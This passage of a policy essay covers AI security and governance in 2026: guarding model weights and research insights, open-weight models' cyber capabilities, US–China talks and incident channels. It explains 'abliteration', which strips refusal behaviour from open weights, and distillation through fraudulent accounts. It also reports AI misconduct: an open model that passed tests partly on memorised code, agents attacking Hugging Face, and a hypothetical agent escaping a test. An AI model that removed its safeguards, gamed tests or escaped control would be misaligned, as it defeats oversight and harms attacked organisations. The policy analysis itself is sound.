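Weights are easier to defend than technical knowledge because they sit in a large file. A company can keep few copies, encrypt them, let very few people read them and limit how fast data leaves the servers. If a model has one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, and the servers can send out only one megabyte per second, a thief would need more than eleven days to copy the file, which gives the company time to notice. A clear description of a new training method might take up two kilobytes, which the same connection could send in two thousandths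 of a second, and an employee could simply remember it.

Restricting outgoing data only partly protects even the weights. The model must still send answers to customers, so an intruder can hide stolen data in ordinary traffic, and a rival can use the answers for distillation. The restriction also doesn't stop someone from walking out with a storage device. The higher levels therefore combine it with physical security and checks on staff.

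### Why insights are harder to hold

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified 44 attack vectors, or ways of obtaining insights, in nine categories. Many have little to do with computers. The experts they consulted rated human intelligence gathering, such as befriending or recruiting an employee, as highly feasible for every kind of attacker, including amateurs.

A company also cannot protect its insights if it neglects its weights, because a thief who has the weights may be able to work out some of the techniques behind them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues therefore treat weight security as the foundation and the insight levels as additions to it. The two levels can differ, so a company that thinks spies mainly want its finished model might choose level 4 for the weights and level 2 for the insights.

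The main defence is compartmentalisation, which means dividing information so that few people or systems hold all of it. In a laboratory training a large model, one group might know how to select the data and another how to keep thousands of chips working together, while only a few managers know how the methods combine. If 200 people know a complete method and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 63%. Limiting the method to 20 people reduces that chance to about 10%.

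The 180 people who no longer know the method cannot improve it or notice its mistakes. An engineer who sees a strange result might need the withheld part to understand it. Szilard's wartime colleagues had a similar problem when the British committed to deuterium without knowing the American result on carbon. A company can reduce this loss by letting a reviewer see several groups' work, although that reviewer then becomes an attractive target.

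### What the higher levels would cost

Levels 1 and 2 are mostly ordinary good practice, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think frontier developers could probably begin on level 3 now. Level 3 already causes some difficulty for research, because formal classification requires somebody to judge an idea's importance early. A technique can look minor until another team finds that it halves the cost of training. A laboratory that classifies too little will miss such techniques, but one that classifies too much will have its researchers spending their time asking for permission.

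The costs rise sharply at levels 4 and 5, where the isolated facilities may need shielding against the faint electronic signals equipment gives off. Protecting weights also becomes demanding at these levels, but the company can concentrate on the places that hold the file, whereas protecting insights disrupts the researchers' daily work. The limits on travel and communication would keep the people with the most to contribute away from open conferences, and a doctoral student could hardly base a public thesis on work inside such a facility.

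Foreign staff would face the greatest difficulty. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include government-standard vetting among the measures at these levels, and the US normally gives security clearances only to its own citizens. An Indian researcher at a California laboratory might fail the vetting even though India signed the San Francisco Declaration. The laboratory would then lose the researcher, who would take whatever methods they knew with them, perhaps to a competitor with weaker security. Allies could avoid some of these losses by accepting each other's vetting. The Five Eyes countries have shared secrets for decades, but ten governments with very different security services would probably need years to cooperate as closely.

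Brass-Gershovich and colleagues deliberately do not say which insights need which level. It would be sensible to reserve levels 4 and 5 for a few techniques directly linked to severe harm, since most advantages from an insight fade within years. A university could then keep publishing ordinary AI research and send a rare dangerous result to a facility that can hold it securely.

### Whether allies could share one standard, and who would inspect it

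A common standard is easiest to imagine for weights. Allies could adopt RAND's security levels and agree that, for example, any data centre holding the weights of a model with serious cyber capabilities must reach level 3 at once and level 4 by a set date. Location would matter less than under the AI Diffusion rule, so a well-protected site in Abu Dhabi could qualify even if a badly protected one in California did not.

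The levels would need more detail before anyone could enforce them. RAND defines each one by the attacker it should stop, and an inspector can't directly test whether a laboratory would withstand a foreign intelligence service. An inspector can, however, count the copies of the weights, check who has access and hire a team to attempt a theft. These checks work much less well for technical insights, because a laboratory can prove that it classifies documents and trains its staff, but not that nobody described a secret method to an outsider.

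Under an arrangement called the Common Criteria, about 30 countries already recognise security certificates that their partners issue for products such as firewalls and smart cards. This recognition mostly covers the less demanding levels of testing, because governments prefer to do the most sensitive checks themselves. An AI standard would probably follow the same pattern, with mutual recognition up to level 3 and closer agreements between a few allies above that.

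The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), which nine governments and nine companies signed on 9 November 2026, could serve as a template for inspection. Its signatories commit to safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, with oversight by those authorities and evaluation by independent third parties. The declaration covers model safety in general and does not mention theft of weights, but the same division of work could apply to preventing it. Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the declaration, but the US government did not. Only Japan and the UK signed both the Paris and San Francisco texts.

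Suppose an American developer stores its weights in Abu Dhabi to serve customers in India. The Emirati authorities control access to the building, and the US government can put pressure on the developer. Britain has no authority over either, but attackers could use a stolen copy of the weights against its hospitals. If the Emirati authorities inspected the site alone, the other governments might suspect them of protecting a profitable industry. If the US inspected it alone, the Emiratis would reasonably ask to inspect sites in California in return, which the US would be very unlikely to allow.

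A joint team could inspect sites that host weights outside the developer's home country, and national authorities could inspect the developer's own laboratories. The other governments would receive a short certificate stating the security level reached, the date and the method. The full inspection report should stay with the developer and the inspectors, because a list of weaknesses at a site holding a dangerous model would itself be high-risk information.

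## Open-weight models released outside any agreement

Checking how well a developer guards its weights does not help if the developer decides to publish them. Publication makes the model available in every country, including those whose own companies had agreed to withhold similar models. In the earlier calculation of leaks among many holders, a single developer that intends to publish makes release certain. The strongest open-weight models of 2026 come mostly from Chinese companies, none of which signed the White House pledges or joined the Frontier Model Forum.

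### What a developer gives up by publishing

A developer that publishes a model's weights permanently loses the ability to monitor for misuse, ban customers, improve its filters or withdraw the model, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by the UK's AI Security Institute. The main remaining safeguard is training the model to refuse harmful requests, which anyone with the weights can often easily reverse.

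One way to do so is "abliteration". In its usual form, a user compares the model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests and finds the direction r that best separates them. The user then removes that direction from each matrix of weights W that could produce it:

W′ = W − r rᵀW,

where r has length 1. The altered model largely loses the internal signal that leads to a refusal, while most of its other abilities survive. Anthropic did this to GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai (also called Zhipu), and found that it refused less but could still do most normal tasks, as reported by Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*.

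*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) points out that most open-weight models do not meet the stricter definition of open source, which also requires releasing the training data and code. A company can therefore release a dangerous capability while keeping its algorithmic insights secret.

### Who publishes, and why

The leading Chinese developers are Z.ai, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models), DeepSeek and Alibaba. Alibaba publishes many of its Qwen models but has kept some of the stronger ones on its own servers. Mistral is the best-known European developer. In the United States, Google and OpenAI have published weights for models smaller than their flagships, and the start-up Thinking Machines offers an open-weight model that fits on a single high-end chip. Chinese companies built seven of the ten models that developers used most on OpenRouter, a marketplace for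 AI models, in August 2026, according to a Mozilla report described in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

Developers give different reasons for releasing open-weight models. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that secrecy gives only a temporary lead and that publishing helps to attract talent. Mistral wrote in 2023 that open models could offer an alternative to an emerging AI oligopoly. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it said it wanted people to build on American technology shaped by democratic values.

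Customers have more practical reasons for choosing open models. A bank can run one on its own machines, so its data never reaches the developer and nobody can change or switch off the model without the bank's consent. That control looked more valuable after the shutdown of Anthropic's models in June 2026. Open models can also be cheap. The European bank Revolut cut its coding costs by 90% after moving 2,000 engineers from American models to Chinese open-weight ones, according to Cybernews' *Open-weight AI models test cybersecurity defenses*.

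These motives affect what a developer might agree to. A company that publishes to attract business could perhaps hold back a model's most dangerous capabilities without losing many customers. One that wants to free its users from American control is unlikely to accept an American veto over what it publishes.

### How far open models are behind

Epoch AI, an American research organisation, estimates that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between 1 January and 28 May 2026, on an index that combines many benchmarks. For each day, Epoch found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. It then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

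Epoch resampled its benchmark results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as having caught up with a closed model if the open model beat it in at least 5% of these recalculations, so an open model could qualify with a lower score. When Epoch required a higher score, the gap between open and closed models grew to six months. The gap averaged 8 index points, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

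Epoch warns that its four-month estimate of the gap between open and closed models may be too low. Open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more heavily to public ones, and closed laboratories do not always release their best models. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two, which would make it close to eight months. But it also cautions that faults at the outside companies that host open models for private tests can make those models look worse than they are.

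AISI measured cyber skills separately, giving each model five attempts at each of 70 short tasks. The tasks ranged from ones suited to a technically trained novice to ones that need an expert with at least ten years' experience. Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June 2026, performed about as well as closed models released four months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched a closed model five months older.

The institute also had models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI thinks the 32-step attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model that was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier. AISI's headline range of four to seven months therefore fits GLM-5.2 better than V4-Pro.

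AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence because it rests on fewer tests, and the simulated networks had no defenders responding to the attack. The institute did little to draw out the open models' best performance, so it may have slightly underestimated them. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released from January to September 2025. The narrowing may not continue. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) put the gap at six to seven months that October, using Epoch's separate index of cyber skills. The two methods differ too much to tell whether the gap had widened since July.

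A published model can also be hard to run. The weights of Moonshot's Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla lists a recommended set-up of at least 64 AI chips. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on one chip scored 23 points below the leader. A criminal group could rent a larger machine, but that would cost money and might leave a trail. This protection weakens with time. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a 2025 finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match frontier performance within a year or less.

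### The limited release of Claude Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but withheld it from the public because of its cyber abilities. Earlier models could find software flaws. According to *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), the company's main concern was that Mythos Preview could also write programs that take advantage of those flaws, called exploits, and combine them into a complete attack.

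Anthropic gave access through Project Glasswing, whose first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. It also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. The selection favoured American companies.

Partners used the time to look for flaws in their own products and in open-source code that many companies share. Mozilla, which had early access, reported that one April release of its Firefox browser fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with Mythos Preview. An attacker who later obtained a similar model could not use those flaws against anyone who had installed the update.

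The gaps that Epoch and AISI measured suggest roughly when an open-weight model might match Mythos Preview. Adding Epoch's four-month gap to 7 April gives early August 2026, and its stricter six-month gap gives early October. AISI's range for cyber skills runs from early August to early November. Both projections assume that open developers would catch up with Mythos Preview as quickly as they did with earlier models. AISI declined to assume this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance.

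In July, open-weight models still seemed to be well behind the best closed models at writing exploits. Drew Dennison, co-founder of the security company Semgrep, said of exploit-writing that "Nothing open-weight is close to that", in SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming*. The same month, the American and British testing institutes jointly examined Kimi K3, an open-weight model. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, it did not run code of its choice, the most serious outcome, on any of 41 tasks from a test called ExploitBench. The most capable closed models, with safeguards off, did so on an average of 20.

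Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August, just over four months after Mythos Preview. It first limited the model to selected security partners, much as Anthropic had done, and held back the weights. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI, told Baptista and Chen that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly cited safety as a reason for such a delay before. The weights were public by the end of September.

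The tests of whether GLM-5.3 is an equal measure different skills. Z.ai published the first three results below, and Anthropic ran the last comparison.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known software flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83%, Mythos Preview |
| Overall ExploitBench score | 54.4% | 78.0%, Mythos 5 |
| Exploit tasks completed in six hours (ExploitGym) | 130 | 247, Mythos 5 |
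| Complete exploits on ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts, Mythos Preview |

Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports GLM-5.3's CyberGym score. The figure for Mythos Preview comes from *Section 3*, an online summary of Anthropic's documentation. The comparisons with Mythos 5, Mythos Preview's more capable successor, come from eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

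Anthropic's comparison is the most informative because it concerns the skill that led the company to limit Mythos Preview. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 12.2% of attempts and Mythos Preview in 13.7%. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 2.3 percentage points, so chance alone could explain the 1.5-point difference. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has a reason to stress the dangers of open weights, but it gains nothing from making GLM-5.3 look as capable as its own restricted model.

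Other results are less favourable to GLM-5.3. Counting back Lee and Barry's six to seven months from the model's August launch gives January or February, before Mythos Preview, while counting back from their October publication gives roughly the date Mythos Preview was announced. The security company Irregular ran 13 simulated attacks with GLM-5.3, which completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that, in a separate test on finding planted flaws, code the model had memorised contributed to about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. High scores on tests built from public code may therefore partly reflect memorisation.

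An open-weight model close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits had therefore appeared within six months, as one would expect from the gaps. Nobody has shown that it matches Mythos Preview across all cyber skills. The jump from Kimi K3's failures in July to GLM-5.3's results also shows that an average gap is a poor guide to when a particular dangerous skill will spread.

### What attackers could do with it

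Security patches can help an attacker who has an open-weight model. Mozilla publishes the code for a security fix before the update reaches Firefox users, and the change shows where the flaw is. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) describes using GLM-5.3 to turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. A victim only had to open a malicious web page. In a test by Anthropic, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash combined two known flaws into an exploit for $20.40, with 20 minutes of human attention.

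Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who supports open models, initially argued that the alarm over Mythos had been exaggerated. He thought that if its weights had leaked in April, cyber incidents would have increased but society would have been more or less fine. GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and he saw little public evidence of new harm more than a month after its release. After a wave of serious vulnerability disclosures that some called "Black October", Lambert (2026) largely stood by his view in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* but admitted he was nervous about it.

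Lambert is right that an exploit is only one step towards harm. The Firefox attacker still has to get people to visit the page, and then use the stolen files. But October's disclosures do not settle the dispute. A rise could mean that attackers are finding more flaws, that defenders are, or both, and nobody has shown how much of it came from open models. Z.ai itself had published a list of 2,436 flaws it found in 269 open-source projects.

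### Distillation

Distillation is a second way for a capability to leave a restricted group. The copier sends another developer's model a large number of prompts, perhaps through accounts under false names, and saves the answers. It then adjusts its own model's weights θ to make those answers more likely, by maximising

Σ log p_θ(answer | prompt)

over all the saved pairs. The copier needs its own base model and computing power, but the original model has already done some of the hardest work by producing good answers. Skills that the original developer's safeguards block are harder to copy this way, because they rarely appear in the answers.

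OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek distilling its models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese developer, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach, so a developer would struggle to spot the campaign by checking accounts individually. These figures come from a competitor, and they don't measure how much the exchanges improved the three companies' models.

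The joint response has been limited to sharing warnings, through the Frontier Model Forum and the US agencies' public alert of September 2026. A developer that learns which accounts attacked a rival can look for similar activity among its own customers. Neither measure binds the accused companies, which can open new accounts or buy access through a reseller.

Stopping distillation might widen the gap, but the Mythos case suggests that the gap would not last long. Only Anthropic's partners could query Mythos Preview, yet within months Z.ai produced a model with a similar ability to write exploits. Z.ai says it did this partly by training GLM-5.3 on cyber tasks in controlled environments. If that is true, vetting customers could not have prevented the advance.

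### Whether restriction moves the risk elsewhere

In *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), Vinicius Santana Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues against relying on restriction. He notes that most countries cannot train a frontier model. Only 39 have public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the chips AI needs. If governments restrict open weights without providing a supervised alternative, he expects users to turn to informal channels, foreign cloud services and providers outside Western rules. Regulators would then see less of what people do with AI, and poorer countries would depend even more on American and Chinese companies.

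His evidence is indirect. He cites chip smuggling and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools, but neither shows what happens when a government restricts open weights. The measured gap between open and closed models is better evidence for his argument. If Washington stopped American companies from publishing weights, users could still download a Chinese model only a few months behind the best closed models. On this view, the AI Diffusion rule's exemption for open weights made some sense, because restricting them would have lost American developers users without making the capability unavailable.

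The argument that open weights reduce dependence is weaker for the largest models. A government in a country with no AI chips cannot run Kimi K3 domestically, even though the weights are free. It could run a smaller model, but that would lag the leading models by much more than four months. Open weights make the government less dependent on the developer, but it may still have to rent foreign computers.

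Openness can help defenders too. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, the company used GLM-5.2 in its defence, partly because it could not access sufficiently capable closed models. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Henry Papadatos of the research organisation SaferAI calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its methods within a week, faster than a hospital can. The Hugging Face case shows that limiting a model's release can exclude organisations that urgently need it. A developer could reduce this problem by giving emergency access to any verified victim of an attack.

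### How much delay is worth

Restriction can serve its supporters' purpose even if it is temporary. AISI describes the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time, in which defenders who have the best closed models can act before attackers get something similar without safeguards. A four-month gap is enough for two rounds of repairs even at an organisation that takes 50 days to fix a flaw. But somebody with access must first find the flaws and tell the organisation about them.

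A restriction gives defenders more time only if it delays the first open release. Suppose four developers could publish a dangerous model 4, 5, 7 and 10 months after a comparable closed model is released. Defenders gain one month if only the first developer holds back, and six if the first three do. Persuading the leader alone may achieve little when the next developer is close behind.

Z.ai may have had a longer lead than that on exploits, given how poorly Kimi K3 did in July. By November, DeepSeek had a model that did at least as well as GLM-5.3 at a different skill, finding flaws in web applications. The security firm A Security tested seven models on applications it
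had built for the test and planted with flaws, so none of the models could have memorised them. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86%, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. If Z.ai had kept its weights private indefinitely, defenders might have gained a few months at most on that kind of attack.

The value of a few months' delay also depends on the type of danger. Defenders can use the time to fix software flaws, so each month makes a later release less harmful. A few months help less against a model that can help design a virus, because there is no equivalent patch for people. Delay would still help if governments used it to stockpile vaccines or screen orders for genetic material, but that work takes years. AISI also warns that the gap measured for cyber skills is not a reliable guide to the gap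 in biology.

### Grading openness by tested risk

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers publish a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. Safer models could be fully open, and developers would restrict or withhold more dangerous ones. This would not restrict most open-weight models, since few come near the abilities that worried Anthropic. Release decisions would also depend on test results rather than on general arguments about openness.

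Before publishing a model, a developer would have to test it as attackers will use it, not only in the version that refuses dangerous requests. Testers should first remove the refusals, as Anthropic did with GLM-5.3, and fine-tune the model for the dangerous task. They would also need new problems, because Irregular found memorised code.

Özcan and colleagues acknowledge the main obstacle, which is that one company can publish a model with hardly any evaluation even if another considers it too dangerous to publish. Gomes proposes putting part of the control in hardware, using chips that can prove what kind of work they are doing and limiting large jobs that lack such proof. Chips already in use may lack these features, and replacing them would take far longer than the four to seven months in which open models catch up. Hardware controls came too late for GLM-5.3, but they might help with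 later generations of models.

Staged release, in which developers share a model with security partners before publishing its weights, needs no new chips. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.3 so that its partners could look for flaws using the same model attackers would soon have. Other open developers could do the same for a fixed period, perhaps 90 days, whenever a model crosses an agreed threshold. They would lose less business than under a ban because they could still publish the weights afterward. Because open models lag behind closed ones, these developers and their governments also have some notice. If a closed model shows a dangerous skill in January, they have until about May to agree on the test and choose the partners.

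## US–China talks and the British plan for a G20 pact

Chinese developers publish most of the strongest open-weight models, so an agreement to delay such releases would achieve little without China's support. In 2026 two attempts at coordination extended beyond America's allies. The United States and China agreed in September to warn each other about serious AI incidents. Britain wants to use its coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies that includes both countries, to negotiate an AI pact. By early December the warning channel had apparently not opened, and the pact had no text.

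### What Washington and Beijing announced

According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), the American and Chinese presidents first discussed AI at a meeting in 2023. Officials from the two countries held a separate dialogue on it in Geneva in May 2024. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons.

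Xi visited Washington in September 2026, and on the 26th both governments said they would set up a channel for AI-related incidents and hold talks on the technology's risks and benefits. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* describes the Chinese statement as one page long with few details. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House promised a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November.

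President Trump set limits the same day, telling reporters that the US was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China, because America led by at least a year. Earlier in 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were about four months behind the best closed ones, which suggests a smaller lead. Even if the true gap is twice that, Trump overestimates the lead that secrecy protects, which makes him less willing to share.

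In a speech on 10 November, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said he expected the two sides to use the talks to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also mentioned the direct channel for alerts and said that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

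Six days later the channel was still not working. VOA, citing Reuters, reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, had discussed the emergency mechanism in September, but that the two governments still relied mostly on direct contact between senior officials. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

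Two officials who know each other may settle a misunderstanding directly faster than a new office could, but only if both are willing to answer. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister refused a call from his American counterpart. Relying on ministers would also delay engineers who need to stop a runaway AI agent, because their warning would have to pass through two ministers' offices.

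### What the Shenzhen meeting produced

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but that the leaders announced no major breakthrough and the US had not published its own account by the next day. Neither government appears to have announced that the channel had opened or that they had exchanged any test methods.

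The most specific result concerned weapons. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as telling CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) gives a more general Chinese version, in which Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The two governments have not published a common text, so Bessent's version is only one side's description of the conversation.

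Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced American chips, and China threatened countermeasures. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* notes that chips did not come up in Trump's opening remarks or in the Chinese account of the meeting. The two countries' trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027, and Trump's party lost both chambers of Congress in November, which makes it harder for him to deliver what he promises Xi.

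Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump said that the US and China could set up safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) quotes Cui Fan, a trade economist in Beijing, who thinks Washington wants to manage risks jointly while keeping its technological advantage. That seems accurate, and China could accept such an arrangement for some kinds of information. The two sides can exchange warnings while still competing, provided the warnings do not help the recipient win.

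### What rivals can safely tell each other

Bucknall and colleagues offer a way to decide which exchanges meet that condition. (Thurnherr, who proposed the sorting scheme for test results held by the British and American institutes, is one of them.) They ask four questions about any proposed cooperation:

- Could it push forward dangerous AI capabilities everywhere?
- Could it help the rival catch up or get ahead?
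- Could it expose other sensitive information, such as weaknesses in a country's power grid?
- Could it give a partner an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software?

Cold War rivals found some information they could share safely. In the early 1960s the US gave the Soviet Union the basic design of permissive action links, devices that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. Each country benefited if the other's weapons were harder to misuse, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Under the later Open Skies Treaty, countries flew unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution, so each government knew in advance how much the others could see.

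Bucknall and colleagues apply their questions to four areas of AI safety work.

| Area | Example | Main risks | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about hardware and security systems, or a back door lets one side fake compliance | More suitable |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident, or standards for guarding weights | States push for standards that favour their own companies | More suitable |
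| Infrastructure | Shared computers or software for safety research | A partner uses the computers to build something dangerous, or tampers with them | Less suitable |
| Evaluation | Joint tests of a model's cyber skills | Testers reveal how to get more out of a model, or gain access to a secret one | Less suitable |

Protocols do best because they mostly contain what every party already knows. Verification can similarly avoid the second risk by confirming a claim both sides have already seen instead of uncovering new facts about a model. Developers could also build the verification tools in the open and pay outsiders to find back doors.

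The grades are rough judgments based on the researchers' reasoning and a few historical examples. Bucknall and colleagues grade only the risks of cooperation and leave the benefits for later work, although a government might reasonably accept a larger risk to prevent a larger disaster. They also say that the two harder areas contain safe topics. For instance, Chinese and American researchers could compare software for running tests without comparing the tests themselves.

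### The questions applied to an incident notice

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test at a company in Shanghai and starts attacking the computers of a port in California. Chinese officials send a notice telling Washington when the agent escaped, which network addresses it is using, whether the company can still stop it, and whom to call. The port could block those addresses within minutes.

None of these facts would help anyone train a better model. The notice would reveal that a Chinese company has an agent capable of such an attack, but the attack would soon reveal that anyway. The addresses might expose something about the company's network, but that is acceptable if they help to end the attack. If the agent is using an unknown software flaw, the company should give the details to the program's maker and leave them out of the notice. A full log of the agent's actions would fail the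 test, because it could show a rival how to repeat the attack. A fixed form with a few fields would keep such details out, much as the agreed sensors did under the Open Skies Treaty.

The fourth question is harder to answer, because a government could send a false notice to disguise a deliberate attack as an accident. Say American officials initially think an accident and a deliberate attack equally likely. They believe China would send a notice after 80% of accidents and, as a trick, after 20% of deliberate attacks. When a notice arrives, the probability that the attack was deliberate falls from 50% to

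0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 0.8) = 20%.

If no notice arrives, the same reasoning raises it to 80%. If China sent notices equally often in both cases, the Americans would learn nothing from them. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate a real danger. Once a channel exists, silence looks suspicious, even if the only reason is that nobody was on duty. The two governments should therefore staff the channel around the clock and test it regularly before they rely on it.

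The two countries also need to agree on what counts as a serious incident. Bucknall and colleagues list this among the tasks for a shared protocol, along with deciding what each side must report and to whom. One workable threshold would be whether an agent outside its developer's control has reached a computer in the other country. This would be much easier to apply than a threshold based on damage, because it may take days to find out how much damage was done.

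The channel also depends on companies, because a government can only pass on what it knows. Anthropic has promised to tell the US government quickly about serious failures of its safeguards, but the White House accord of September 2026 did not require its signatories to warn any government. If an American company kept quiet about an escaped agent, the US government would have nothing to pass on, and officials in Beijing might interpret its silence as a sign of guilt.

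### The questions applied to a dangerous-capability test

Bessent's other aim, sharing ways of testing models, is riskier because the techniques testers use to draw out a model's best performance also work outside the test. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a language model to "think step by step", which greatly improved results on many tasks and which developers later built into some of their models. If American testers explained how they got a model to take over a simulated company network, Chinese developers might be able to get more out of their own models, and American developers might gain in the same way from Chinese testers' explanations.

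A developer can also use the test to make a model better at attacking networks, because the score shows whether each change has helped. If the simulation copies real companies' defences, it exposes them too. A joint test of an unreleased model would even give the rival's staff access to the model itself.

Bessent spoke only of "best practices", which could mean something much safer. The two sides could agree on how many attempts to give a model, what counts as success, and how to check that it has not memorised the answers. Such rules are closer to a protocol than to an evaluation, and would help each country interpret the other's published results. Rivals could also safely compare tests of less sensitive behaviour, such as how often a model gives false or biased answers.

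Another option is for both sides to test the same open-weight model. American and British testers examined Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, and Chinese institutes could run their own tests on it. The two sides could then compare scores without revealing their prompts or giving each other access to a secret model. Some information would still leak, since a much higher score would show that one side was better at drawing out dangerous skills. That risk seems tolerable for a model that anyone can already download.

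### China's case for a framework under the United Nations

China would prefer to settle these questions in a much larger forum. The fullest recent statement of this view is *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), from the Beijing-based World Internet Conference. Chinese institutes wrote it, with contributions from Chinese companies such as Alibaba Cloud and Tencent and from several foreign academics. One of the paper's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, works at Cambridge. The paper follows official Chinese policy closely, though it is not a government document.

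It argues that AI's risks cross borders, so national or regional rules cannot contain them, and proposes a framework centred on the United Nations. The UN has already begun to build parts of such a framework. The General Assembly has agreed to establish an independent scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue on AI governance. China has added its own initiatives, including a Global AI Governance Action Plan and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization.

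The conference's report also criticizes export controls, which it says have not effectively stopped AI from spreading and may weaken the countries that impose them. Chinese open-weight models give the first claim some support. But China is the main target of the American controls and would benefit if they ended, so when it calls for openness it is also asking for access to chips. It objects to closed groupings, such as the one that signed the San Francisco Declaration, for the same reason.

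The great advantage of a UN framework is that it would include almost every country. With 193 members, however, it would be poorly suited to sharing secrets and better suited to shared definitions and scientific reviews. The conference reports about 400 AI incidents in 2019 and more than 7,900 in 2024, but existing incident databases rely on news articles, as Bucknall and colleagues point out, so some of that increase may reflect greater press interest. A common definition and reports from companies would give a more reliable count.

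### The countries that declined to sign summit declarations

Some countries have declined to sign even general statements. About 60 countries, including China, supported the declaration of an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but the US and Britain did not sign it. The British government said that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address national security. JD Vance, the American vice president, warned at the summit that excessive regulation could kill the industry. The US, Britain and China all endorsed the declaration of the New Delhi summit in February 2026, which relied on voluntary initiatives. The US did not join the Paris Declaration of November 2026, whose signatories accept official oversight and independent evaluation.

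The American choices suggest that the United States objects more to international oversight than to joint statements. Britain's own plan currently lacks practical detail, which is awkward because Britain gave the same reason for its refusal in 2025.

### Burnham's plan for Manchester

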